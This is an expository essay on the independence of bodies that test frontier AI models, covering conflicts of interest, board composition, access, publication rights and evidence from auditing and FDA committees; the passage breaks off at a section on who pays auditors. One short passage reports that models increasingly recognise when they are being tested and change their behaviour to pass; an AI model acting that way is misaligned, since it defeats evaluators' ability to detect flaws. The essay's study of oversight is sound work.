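# What makes an AI evaluation body independent: boards, funding, staff, access and careers

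## What independence means for a body that tests AI systems

An AI evaluator is a person or body outside a developer that tests the developer's AI systems, or examines its safety practices, and reports a conclusion. The systems that attract most concern come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few people outside these companies and their evaluators can inspect the systems closely, so governments, customers and the public rely heavily on what evaluators report. How far they can trust a report depends on whether the evaluator was free to say what it found. In September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of six companies signed a document at the White House in which they voluntarily undertook to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditors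 in older fields have argued for decades over what "independent" requires.

### What evaluators do

In a typical evaluation, researchers give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others test for misbehaviour such as lying, and some examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

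Several of the best-known evaluators are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and Transluce is a research group whose head of governance also chairs the evaluators' industry body, the AI Evaluator Forum. Other evaluators are commercial, such as the consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place staff inside Anthropic. Governments have also set up institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), through which nine countries and the European Union coordinate such work, calls third-party evaluators "crucial". A developer may also convene a panel of experts. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one whose members tried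 out their own biological scenarios, from start to finish, on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request. They then scored how far the model's guidance would help a novice, and OpenAI used their survey answers in its own assessment.

Developers also test their own models extensively. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons why this is not enough. People who work closely together come to share assumptions and may miss a risk that a newcomer would notice. And the company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also wants to release it, so its safety staff may feel pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Auditors of public money in the United States work under a rule against auditing their own work. The rule appears in *Government Auditing Standards* (2002), the professional code written by the Government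 Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact when the interests of the party it examines, its funder or a government do not sway its conclusions. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to think that they had. This distinction comes from auditing. GAO calls the first "independence of mind" and defines it as a state of mind that lets an auditor work unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. GAO assesses the second from the viewpoint of a "reasonable and informed third party" who weighs every relevant fact that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know.

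That last clause makes the appearance test stricter than a test of public image. Suppose an evaluator is quietly negotiating for a job at the company whose model she is testing. Newspaper readers see nothing wrong because they don't know about the negotiations, but GAO's imagined outsider does, so the evaluator fails the test.

Nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind, so rules about independence deal largely with circumstances, above all conflicts of interest. These are ties, such as a fee, shares or a hoped-for job, that give an evaluator a reason to favour one conclusion. Accenture's work at Anthropic is an example. NPR found that the firm already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of its AI tools in other companies, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. This doesn't mean that Accenture's evaluators will judge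 badly, but it gives an informed outsider a reason to wonder. In GAO's terms, their independence in appearance remains in question until a safeguard addresses the conflict.

An evaluator can have any one of independence, competence, neutrality and authority without the others, though people readily confuse independence with the other three. A retired judge with no ties to the AI industry would be independent of it but very unlikely to find a hidden flaw in a model. Competence may even make independence harder to achieve. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers.

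Neutrality concerns an evaluator's convictions. A researcher who joined a non-profit because she fears advanced AI may have no ties to the developer and still read an ambiguous result as alarming, while a colleague who thinks those fears are overblown may read the same result as harmless. GAO counts bias from strong political or ideological convictions among the threats to an auditor's independence. It is better to treat neutrality and independence separately here because they need different remedies. Changing who pays an evaluator, or how long she must wait before taking a job in industry, does not change her convictions.

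Authority is the power to ensure that findings have consequences. METR made this distinction when it said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had tested early versions of both, but its confidentiality agreement gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision to release. Even a wholly honest and skilled evaluator in that position would leave the public no better informed.

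### Independent of whom?

A body that tests AI systems most obviously needs to be independent of the developer, and the auditing code requires little beyond this kind of independence. When one party orders an audit of another, GAO requires the auditor to be independent only of the party being audited. For example, an auditor whom a legislature sends to examine a government agency must have no ties to the agency, but the rule does not cover ties to the legislature.

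This leaves out several interests that matter for AI evaluators. A philanthropist who pays for tests of a company's models may own shares in that company or a rival, or may have spent years warning the public about AI and hope to see the warnings confirmed. GAO does list pressure from any source outside the audit organisation as a threat, which includes pressure from funders. A government may want its AI industry to outcompete other countries', or may itself be a large customer, and an institute inside that government depends on it for budget and appointments. GAO calls this kind of dependence a structural threat and looks to constitutional or statutory protections against it, such as a head whom the legislature appoints and only the legislature can remove.

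An evaluator can gain independence from one party by becoming dependent on another. A non-profit that refuses all company money still needs a donor, and an institute with a secure public budget still answers to a minister. Calling a body "independent" is therefore incomplete without saying whom it is independent of.

### One evaluation, step by step

SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses what AI models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model before the model's public release in September 2026 and disclosed some of the terms of the arrangement. This case, OpenAI's published contract excerpts and METR's earlier experience show where outside interests can influence an evaluator's work.

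An AI developer usually chooses who evaluates its systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its member firms arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". Funders have influence earlier, because they help decide which evaluators exist for developers to choose from.

Independence also depends on scope and time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days, but SecureBio reported that it reduced the scope of its assessment and received only four. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. GAO counts unreasonable time limits and outside interference with scope as forms of undue influence on an auditor. OpenAI may not have intended to influence the result, since a hurry to release a model can also lead to a short test. Dave Kasten of Palisade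 Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

The developer also decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, whether the safeguards are on, and whether the evaluator may read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers in cybersecurity and biology versions with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the chain of thought. METR had less access in its GPT-4 pilot. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and they never had the final version released to the public.

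A developer that hosts the model during testing could in principle see the questions and prepare its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to work in secure environments where the company cannot observe or influence the tests. OpenAI says it arranges not to retain the evaluator's data "where needed".

Editorial control is the right to decide what a report concludes and how it states those conclusions. GAO treats an outsider's power to overrule the auditor on a report's content as another form of undue influence. A developer can fairly ask to correct factual errors in a draft, but it can use the same exchange of comments to argue for changing "serious" to "moderate". An expert panel has little editorial control, because the company writes the conclusion.

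The developer's rights are spelled out most clearly for publication. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, evaluators must submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before they publish. Until a model is public, OpenAI's confidential information includes the model's outputs and whatever the evaluator created or discovered by using it. OpenAI explains the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after going through it. Some redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, serves everyone. The Canadian government's AI institute, in an article that UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) summarises, argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but for withholding hazardous biological or cyber details. However, a reader of the finished report cannot tell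 whether a cut protects the public or the company.

Finally, the developer decides whether a finding delays a release, changes a safeguard or has no effect. Some findings do lead to changes. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, published by OpenAI, credits the British and American government institutes with work that led to "concrete improvements" in OpenAI's systems. A finding can also affect the evaluator, because the developer will soon have another model to test and will choose an evaluator again. GAO lists the threat of replacing an auditor over a disagreement about its conclusions as another form of undue influence. An AI developer can replace an evaluator without making a threat, by not asking it to test the next model.

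### Unwilling or unable

Interference at these steps can produce two different failures. An evaluator may discover a serious problem and be unwilling to report it, or may be unable to discover it in the first place. Accounting scholars built the distinction into their definition of a good audit. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach", in the wording that Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote. Written out for a flaw in an AI model:

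P(the public learns of the flaw) = P(the evaluator discovers it) × P(the evaluator reports it, once discovered)

The share of flaws the public learns about is the share an evaluator finds multiplied by the share of those it reports, so a high rate for one cannot make up for a very low rate for the other. If a skilled but timid evaluator finds 90% of flaws and reports 40% of those, the public learns of 36%. The result is the same for a fearless evaluator with a weak team that finds 40% and reports 90% of those. Their reports may read alike, since each will often state that the tests found no serious problem.

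Fees and careers affect an evaluator's willingness to report problems. An evaluator that depends on a developer's payments, or whose staff hope to work for that developer, has a reason to keep a bad finding quiet. The quality of the evaluator's staff affects its ability to find problems. Access affects both, because an evaluator with four days and a restricted version of the model will miss things, and one that needs the developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to judge this one leniently.

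Evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. This makes problems even harder to discover, and reforming fees would not help.

### When softening a finding pays

To soften a finding is to omit it, hedge it or describe it in milder words than the evidence warrants. A simple inequality expresses the temptation. Softening pays when

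B > d × L

where B is the value of the future fees, access and jobs that depend on pleasing the developer, d is the chance that somebody finds out, and L is the loss to the evaluator if that happens. Suppose that the developer's goodwill is worth $2 million to an evaluator, and that exposure would cost it $10 million in work from everyone else. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss is $1 million and softening pays. The chance would have to rise above one in five before candour became the cheaper course. The inequality describes a pressure, and plenty of people resist pressure; but it would be unwise to build a system of public assurance on the hope that they always will.

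An evaluator can depend on an AI company for more than payment. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results, which removes the most direct incentive to report favourable ones. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them.

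For AI evaluators, d is probably low. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, and the developer may have changed the model by the time it is public. Disclosure is one way to raise d. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for evaluators to state how they were selected and paid, what conflicts they have, and how much access, time and computing power they received. Evidence from financial auditing, a regulated profession with public records, is only modestly encouraging. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US securities regulator charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented financial statements, or 17%. They caution that auditors were unlikely to be complicit in every case, so the share that should have been charged is unknown. The sample also leaves out misstatements that never came to light.

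A large L can nevertheless outweigh a large B. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of American auditors, found that among companies that might be in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, which warns that a business may not survive. Auditors had more reason to go easy on these clients, and the study attributes their strictness to protecting their reputations. This is only limited reassurance about AI evaluators, because auditors also had courts and a regulator to fear. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still only proposing an accreditation scheme that could expel AI evaluators. Until something like it exists, L for these evaluators consists mostly of reputation.

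Another weakness of the inequality is that it seems to describe a deliberate calculation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, bias usually enters unnoticed, when auditors form a judgement rather than when they report it. The article relies on experiments in which researchers assigned participants to the plaintiff's or defendant's side of a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, gave them the case papers, and asked them to predict what an impartial judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did. Paying participants for accuracy had no measurable effect. When the researchers explained the bias to them, participants came to expect it in their opponents but still denied it in themselves. The bias shrank substantially when participants learned their side only after reading the papers.

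The word "impossibility" is too strong for this evidence, because the participants were playing parties to a dispute, while an auditor at least sets out to be neutral. But if the mechanism applies to auditors even in part, it matters which side of the inequality a reform changes. Raising d or L deters an evaluator who knows she is softening a finding, but it has little effect on one who sincerely reads a borderline result as reassuring, since she believes there is nothing to detect. Reducing B helps in both cases because it weakens the interest that biases the evaluator's judgment. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that evaluators fix their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, which leaves less room for a hopeful interpretation afterwards.

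## Whether the composition of a board can secure independence

The more an evaluator stands to gain from a developer's goodwill, the more tempted it is to soften a finding. An obvious remedy is to put people in charge who gain nothing from that goodwill because they own no shares in the developer, take no fees from it and want no job there. In practice this means rules about who may sit on the governing board, the small group that appoints an organisation's director, approves its budget and answers for its work. Company law has long relied on the same idea. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) call outside directors, who sit on a company's board without working for the company, "the great hope of corporate governance reformers", because reformers expect them to stand up to the chief executive.

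Spelled out, the argument that the right board makes an evaluator independent has four premises:

1. Members without ties to the developer want the findings to be accurate.
2. The board controls the decisions on which the findings depend.
3. The board sees what it needs to see in order to make those decisions well.
4. Members stay independent after their appointment.

If all four premises hold, choosing the right members is enough, and it doesn't matter much who pays the evaluator or gives it access. This strong claim depends on every premise. A more modest claim, that a body with better members will usually do better work than the same body with worse ones, could hold even if one or two premises failed. Most research on boards and committees tests the modest claim, so even a clearly positive result would not settle the strong one.

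### What members without ties want

Klein (2000), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, gives two reasons to expect independent directors to monitor well. They can resist pressure from managers because they do not depend on managers for money, and they have an incentive to build a reputation as capable monitors. In principle, both reasons also apply to the board of an AI evaluator.

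Some of the most direct evidence on whether ties sway expert judgement comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of outside experts to advise it on new drugs. Some of these experts also consult for drug companies or own shares in them. They must declare these interests, so researchers can compare them with the experts' votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examines 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor, the company behind the drug, were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a chance of about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board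 for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, equivalent to a chance of about 83%.

The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with none (the odds ratio of 1.16 was well within what chance could produce). Those who had received honoraria from both sides even had lower odds of voting for the sponsor. A tie seems to do harm by leading a member to favor one side. If so, someone who has advised only OpenAI is a riskier choice for an evaluator's board than someone who has advised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

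The analogy with FDA committees is weaker on questions where AI developers share an interest. When an FDA committee votes on one company's drug, a competitor may lose from its approval, so ties to the company and ties to the competitor would bias members in opposite directions. AI developers also compete, but they may all benefit from light regulation, or from a public that believes models of this kind are safe. On those questions, ties to different developers would bias members in the same direction, and a board full of people with such ties would have no one to offset that bias.

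The FDA votes do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may hire advisers who already think well of its drug. Two earlier and smaller studies, one of them commissioned by the FDA, found no statistically significant link between ties and votes. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict. When they used a broader definition, members with conflicts were less inclined to approve. Cooper and Golec also found that after an act of Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and their members voted for approval more often.

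A plausible explanation is that the people who know a field best are both the ones companies want to hire and the ones most able to see what is wrong with a trial. Whatever the cause, a rule that looked likely to make the committees stricter made them more lenient. Such a rule may make members more willing to report a flaw but less able to find it. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of eighteen studies, found mixed evidence on how members' conflicts relate to their votes.

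The premise also has a gap that voting data cannot close, because having no ties removes a reason to want a false finding without supplying a reason to want a true one. An untied member may be busy, indifferent, or attached to a view of AI that she would be sorry to see refuted. Klein's point about reputation helps only if outsiders can tell good monitoring from bad, which is hard when the tests concern a model that nobody else can examine.

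It can be hard to establish that a board member has no ties to industry. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives to speak for people other than companies and scientists. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) traced these representatives' outside activities, and who funded them, for 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies in the same year. At about 11%, the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Often nobody disclosed these ties to sponsor-funded groups at the meeting. About 2% of the FDA's disclosure form covers involvements of this sort, and representatives are not asked to itemise them.

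Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed votes. Their finding matters because the usual screen covers a person's own fees and shares, while these ties run through organisations. The same could easily happen on the board of an AI evaluator. A member from a university or a campaigning group might hold no stock in any developer while her laboratory or employer relies on a developer's grants or free computing power.

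A defender of the premise can reasonably answer that these problems call for better screening: asking about organisations as well as people, publishing the answers, and giving exclusive ties more weight than shared ones. But screening strict enough to catch every tie would also exclude most of the people who understand the subject, and Cooper and Golec give some reason to think that losing them would make the decisions worse.

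### What the board controls

Even a member with excellent motives can have little effect if the board has nothing to decide. Research on companies is useful because it covers boards that differ considerably in how much they control the outcome being studied.

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, compared the boards of large American companies with those companies' performance over the long term. They measured independence as

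board independence = share of independent directors − share of inside directors

so that a board of ten with seven independent directors, two executives and one former employee would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Companies with higher scores did not perform better than others. One might object that struggling companies bring in independent directors as a cure, which would make independence look worse than it is. Bhagat and Black did find that unprofitable companies increased the independence of their boards, but they found no evidence that the cure worked.

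Later work has not settled the matter. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) studied the years 1998 to 2007, before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American corporate governance. It found a negative relationship between board independence and operating performance before 2002 and a positive one afterwards. Perhaps independent directors became more useful once the new rules gave them a larger role on boards and key committees, but a good deal else changed in those years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes a cleverer comparison. Under the rules' definition of independence, some companies had to replace directors, while others complied because their existing directors now counted as independent. The second group can serve as a placebo because only the label changed,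 so any effect of new directors should appear in the first group alone. The post calls clean evidence on the average effect of requiring independent boards "limited and contested".

Profit may be the wrong measure, because it depends on customers, competitors and luck, over which directors have little control. Directors have more influence over the accounts. A company's audit committee, a subgroup of its board, meets the outside auditors, reviews the financial statements and can arbitrate when managers and auditors disagree. If composition matters anywhere, it should matter there, so Klein looked for an effect there.

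She studied earnings management, the practice of distorting a company's reported performance. The trace it leaves is in accruals, the difference between the profit a company books and the cash its operations bring in. Most accruals are innocent. A shop that sells a sofa in December and receives the money in February has one. Klein therefore estimated what accruals would be normal for a company of that industry and year, given its change in sales and its stock of property, plant and equipment, and treated the remainder as suspicious:

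abnormal accruals = actual accruals − accruals predicted from sales growth and fixed assets

A large remainder in either direction suggests that managers have moved profit from one year to another, but Klein acknowledges that a poor prediction would also leave a remainder.

Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, reports that companies with more independent audit committees or boards had smaller abnormal accruals. When a company made either less independent, abnormal accruals rose by a large amount. The effects were strongest where outside directors were a minority. This is the best evidence that board composition matters, and it comes from ordinary large companies rather than notorious frauds.

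Klein's draft of two years earlier, based on 687 observations of companies in the S&P 500, found less benefit from independence. The only significant difference was between audit committees with and without a majority of independent members. Committees made up wholly of outsiders did no better than the rest, although the American stock exchanges had just begun to require them (with an exception for one member). The independence of the board as a whole made no significant difference once she took other characteristics into account. The published article deserves more weight than the draft, but both found that the trouble is worst when outsiders cannot outvote insiders, which is the most useful finding in practice. It is much less certain that removing the last insider helps further.

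Even a large majority is no guarantee. Enron, whose accounting fraud destroyed it in 2001, had eleven independent directors on a board of fourteen.

Together, these studies support the idea that a board's composition can secure independence where the board directly controls what is at stake, but they give it little support elsewhere. An audit committee has that control because managers must submit the accounts to it. The board of an AI evaluator controls some things, since it can appoint a director, refuse a contract with bad terms, or back a blunt draft. But the developer usually sets the terms of the test, and no board, however independent, could have restored the day that SecureBio lost with OpenAI's Astra model.

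Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose what its Oversight Board could decide and what it could only advise on. Meta launched the Board in 2019 after several crises over what it allowed people to post. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, describes the Board's record. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta was bound by their orders to leave content up or take it down. The Board has also issued more than 300 recommendations, which Meta may decline. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of these in whole or in part.

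That figure is respectable, but it is generous if quoted without qualifications. The Board did the counting, partial adoption counts as a success, and a small change in wording has the same weight as a costly change in policy. More important, the Board's decisions are binding only on individual posts, and anything wider depends on Meta's agreement. An AI evaluator with the same division of power might be free to state that a model gave dangerous advice in a particular test, but have no say over whether the developer released the model, fixed it, or let anyone test the next one. FDA committees are in a similar position, since the agency does not always follow their votes.

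Yoshino and Lemos do not think that good members are enough. They want the overseers of an AI company to be credible, independent and drawn from many regions and cultures, but they also want the oversight body to be able to bind the company on some matters and the company to respond publicly to the rest. They ask that the body publish its reasons and apply standards the company cannot rewrite whenever they become inconvenient. By their account, their fellow member Suzanne Nossel objects that the "constitution" Anthropic publishes for its model Claude does not provide for enforcement or recognise the rights of Claude's users. Even an ideal board could do little with a statement of principles that no one has the power to apply.

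The composition of a board can help secure its independence indirectly, by helping it obtain real powers. Eminent people can refuse to serve unless the charter grants those powers, and a company that wants their names on the letterhead may agree. Some of the Oversight Board's powers may be partly due to such pressure. This is the best argument that composition can secure independence, but it still makes independence depend on the board's powers.

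### What the board sees

Most boards meet occasionally and work from papers written by others. An evaluator's board gets those papers from its staff, who rely on the developer for much of the information in them. A board member who owes the developer nothing can therefore still sign a misleading report in good faith if she was never shown the information that would reveal the problem.

Members of the FDA's committees hear testimony from public speakers before they vote, and the 2026 review found that a quarter of these speakers disclosed financial conflicts of interest. Studies of speakers gave much more consistent results than studies of members. Speakers with conflicts were more likely to testify in favour of the product, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. Regulators have spent years deciding who may serve on the committees, and there are signs that conflicts among members became less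 common after a change in the law in 2007. The review found no similar decline among speakers. A committee whose members have no conflicts may still reach a slanted conclusion if it hears slanted testimony, even if no member has done anything wrong.

Klein's draft cites earlier research, including her own, which found that companies benefit from having senior managers on the board because they know the organisation. The equivalent for an AI evaluator is someone who has trained large models and knows which internal record would settle a question, or which reassuring chart leaves out failed runs. A board without any such person must take more on trust. This is one reason to doubt that a total ban on people from industry is the safest rule.

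Secrecy is a further difficulty because outsiders cannot check what a board saw or how it responded. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, makes this criticism of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public. It also expresses doubt that any single institution can provide enough oversight, and proposes several layers, with independent boards, civil society groups, academic laboratories and councils of users acting as checks on the companies. One of these bodies may notice a problem that another missed.

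Good board members can insist on seeing more. They might hire their own experts, send back a thin report, or decline to endorse an evaluation that rested on too little access. These steps are worth taking, but while staff must answer to their board, a developer that has agreed to a voluntary test can refuse to extend it beyond the agreed week. To get the information it wants, the board needs binding access, which the developer cannot lawfully refuse or withdraw because it dislikes the findings.

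### What happens after appointment

Even a board that starts out well chosen, powerful and well informed has to remain independent for years, while the people it oversees have strong reasons to be pleasant to its members. It can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees, without any change in membership.

A board's independence depends heavily on its members' terms of office. If all five members of a board serve one-year terms, whoever controls renewals can replace the entire board within twelve months, and every member knows it. If they instead serve five-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year, the same person needs three years to appoint a majority. Even with the same members, the two boards differ in how soon an unwelcome finding can cost members their seats and in how many colleagues would remain to defend the finding.

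Yoshino and Lemos's minimum conditions include fixed, staggered terms, removal only for cause, funding that the company cannot take back, and a body that controls its own membership. By their account, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short. The trust is an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its stated mission, and the directors it has appointed now make up a majority of the company's board, giving it much more power than most outside overseers have. But its trustees serve one-year terms, its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders keep powers to override it that few people understand. Yoshino and Lemos still call the trust "genuinely innovative." It may be working well, but outsiders cannot find out whether it is.

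They belong to a body whose model they recommend, and they admit that it is "far from perfect", but their list is still instructive. Global representation concerns who the members are, while most of the other items concern what a company may do to the members or must do in response to them.

Appointing people of strong character may not be enough to make a board independent. Many people in history have resisted pressure, and a retired judge or a scientist near the end of her career may not care about having her term renewed. But character is hard to verify in advance, and an appointing authority that would prefer a quiet board is unlikely to look for it. Character may also help less than one would hope against unnoticed bias of the kind that appeared in the lawsuit experiments. An honest board member who has spent three years in friendly meetings with a developer's safety team may read a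 borderline result as the team does, without feeling any pressure to do so.

Formal labels hide this kind of change. The companies that complied with Sarbanes-Oxley by reclassifying existing directors became more independent on paper, but their boards had the same members. Members also sometimes keep the label of independence while their loyalties change. In either case, an outsider who checks only the list of names and affiliations will learn little about how the board behaves.

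### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence claims independence in its name, so it is a good test of how far membership alone can support that claim. The panel assesses evidence about AI rather than testing models, so it is not an evaluator, but governments will look to it for conclusions they can trust. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report did not establish its independence. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism is unlikely to reflect opposition to the project.

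The panel's membership looks strong. Its forty experts come from different disciplines and regions and serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and member states made the appointments. Tucker and colleagues say they do not doubt the integrity of the panel's most prominent members, but they are concerned about everything around the membership.

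The UN panel has not published its members' declarations of interests, so readers cannot tell whether the members are free of ties. The European Medicines Agency lets anyone search its experts' disclosure forms, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee review confidential declarations. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel adopt the most open of these approaches. This would be an easy improvement, and given Kanter and Mankowitz's findings about the FDA, the declarations should cover the organisations that members help to run.

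It is also unclear how much the panel controls. Its reports have to fit the timetable of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a diplomatic meeting whose dates the panel does not set. Tucker and colleagues could not establish whether the panel chooses its own agenda or whether states can filter what it publishes. At the IPCC, scientists write the Summary for Policymakers, but governments approve it line by line. Tucker and colleagues regard this as a bigger problem for the IPCC's independence than money. Appointing better scientists would not remove the governments' power over the wording.

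The panel's report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Yet its claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, and it doesn't explain how it corrects for any bias in that evidence. The panel may have had little choice, because there is not much other evidence. But this means that forty people with no ties to any developer could still end up repeating the developers' own account of their products.

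Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology, support the panel. The report names them but gives neither amounts nor conditions. The panel's secretariat sits inside a UN office that has its own policies to promote. Tucker and colleagues rightly say that none of this is evidence of capture. It does mean that the panel's claim to independence rests for now on its members' reputations, which should be enough if the argument from composition is correct. Tucker and colleagues would prefer pooled contributions in place of national donations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on when members must step aside, and a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat.

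### Two imaginary bodies

The strong claim and its rivals differ most clearly in a hypothetical case. Body A has a board of distinguished outsiders, none of whom has ever taken money from an AI company. The developer that Body A examines sets the body's budget each year and decides what its staff may see. Body B has several board members from industry, but its money comes from a levy that all developers must pay by law, and its inspectors may enter a developer's premises and demand models, records and interviews. If a developer has trained a model with a serious flaw, which body is more likely to make the flaw public?

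Multiplying the chance of discovery by the chance of publication, as before, gives a rough answer. Suppose A's staff, with limited access, would find 30% of such flaws, and its fearless board would publish 95% of those. The public would learn of 28.5%. If B's inspectors would find 80% and its compromised board would publish only half of those, the public would learn of 40%. These figures are made up, but on them B's board would have to suppress nearly two thirds of what its inspectors found before the public learned more from A.

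A's supporters can reasonably reply that A can say publicly when the developer denies it access, and that such a statement from a distinguished board would be embarrassing. SecureBio did something like this when it disclosed the limits of its Astra test. If customers and governments treated such a statement as a failed test, the developer would have a strong reason to grant access. At present customers and governments have little reason to treat it that way, since short and partial evaluations are common. People would also learn from a public complaint only that something went unexamined, not what was there. The developer will set A's budget again next year, which may discourage A from complaining at all.

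B also has weaknesses. An industry majority could appoint a timid director, direct inspectors towards trivial matters and leave the legal powers unused, in which case the body would discover less as well as publish less. Klein's results suggest that the danger is greatest when outsiders are in the minority. Much would also depend on which companies the members came from. Pham-Kanter's figures would be a warning if they all came from the developer under examination, but members from its competitors might be content to see the flaw published.

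On balance, B is more likely to publish a flaw that only one developer has, provided that people from that developer do not control B's board. This is less certain for a problem that all developers share, such as a weakness in the method they all use to train models to refuse dangerous requests. B's industry members would all have a reason to keep quiet about it, while A's outsiders would speak up if they ever saw the evidence. A sensible legislature would design neither body, since it could give B's powers to A's board.

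### What good members add

Even if a board's composition cannot secure independence by itself, it still matters. The board has to make several decisions under any system of funding and access, and the quality of its members affects how well it makes them.

The board's most important power is to appoint and dismiss the director. She decides day to day which staff to trust, which objections from a developer to accept and how firmly to word a conclusion. If people with an interest in mild reports can dismiss her, she will be aware of that when she edits a draft, even if the organisation's income is secure. A majority of members without such an interest removes that pressure. This also offers a natural explanation for Klein's threshold, since the board votes on these decisions and a minority of outsiders can lose every vote.

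Boards also protect staff from people who are angry with them. A junior researcher who finds that a model helps people make pathogens may face calls from the developer's lawyers, complaints that she misunderstood the system, and hints that the developer will invite another group next time. She needs someone senior to insist on keeping the finding in the report. A director can do this but has to maintain working relations with the developer, so board members who never deal with it can more easily refuse to give in. Members with reputations of their own are particularly useful because a developer that attacks them loses credibility.

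A board's composition also affects the range of questions the body asks, for reasons that have little to do with money. Tucker and colleagues observed that the UN panel's report gives the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and much less attention to inequalities and harms that existing systems cause. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. It may be the right emphasis, but the report does not explain how the panel chose it. A board made up only of computer security specialists could be independent of every developer and still never ask how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. Appointing members with varied backgrounds would partly remedy this, and publishing how the body selects its topics would let outsiders see what it had left out.

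A board can include some members from industry and still keep much of its independence, so long as they are a minority, declare their interests and leave the room when the board discusses their own company's model. These members can tell the others which documents to ask for. Their knowledge is most useful when the board's staff are entitled to receive the documents and its budget does not depend on the company that must provide them.

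## Evidence from other industries on who pays the auditor

A client that hires its own auditor has three powers over it: it pays the fee, chooses which auditor gets the work, and decides whether to hire the same one again. These powers are easy to confuse because one client usually holds all three, but a reform can remove one and leave the others. Suppose a law made every company pay its audit fee into a public account, which passed the money to whichever auditor the company had named. The company would no longer pay the auditor directly, but the auditor would still lose next year's work if the company disliked its report.

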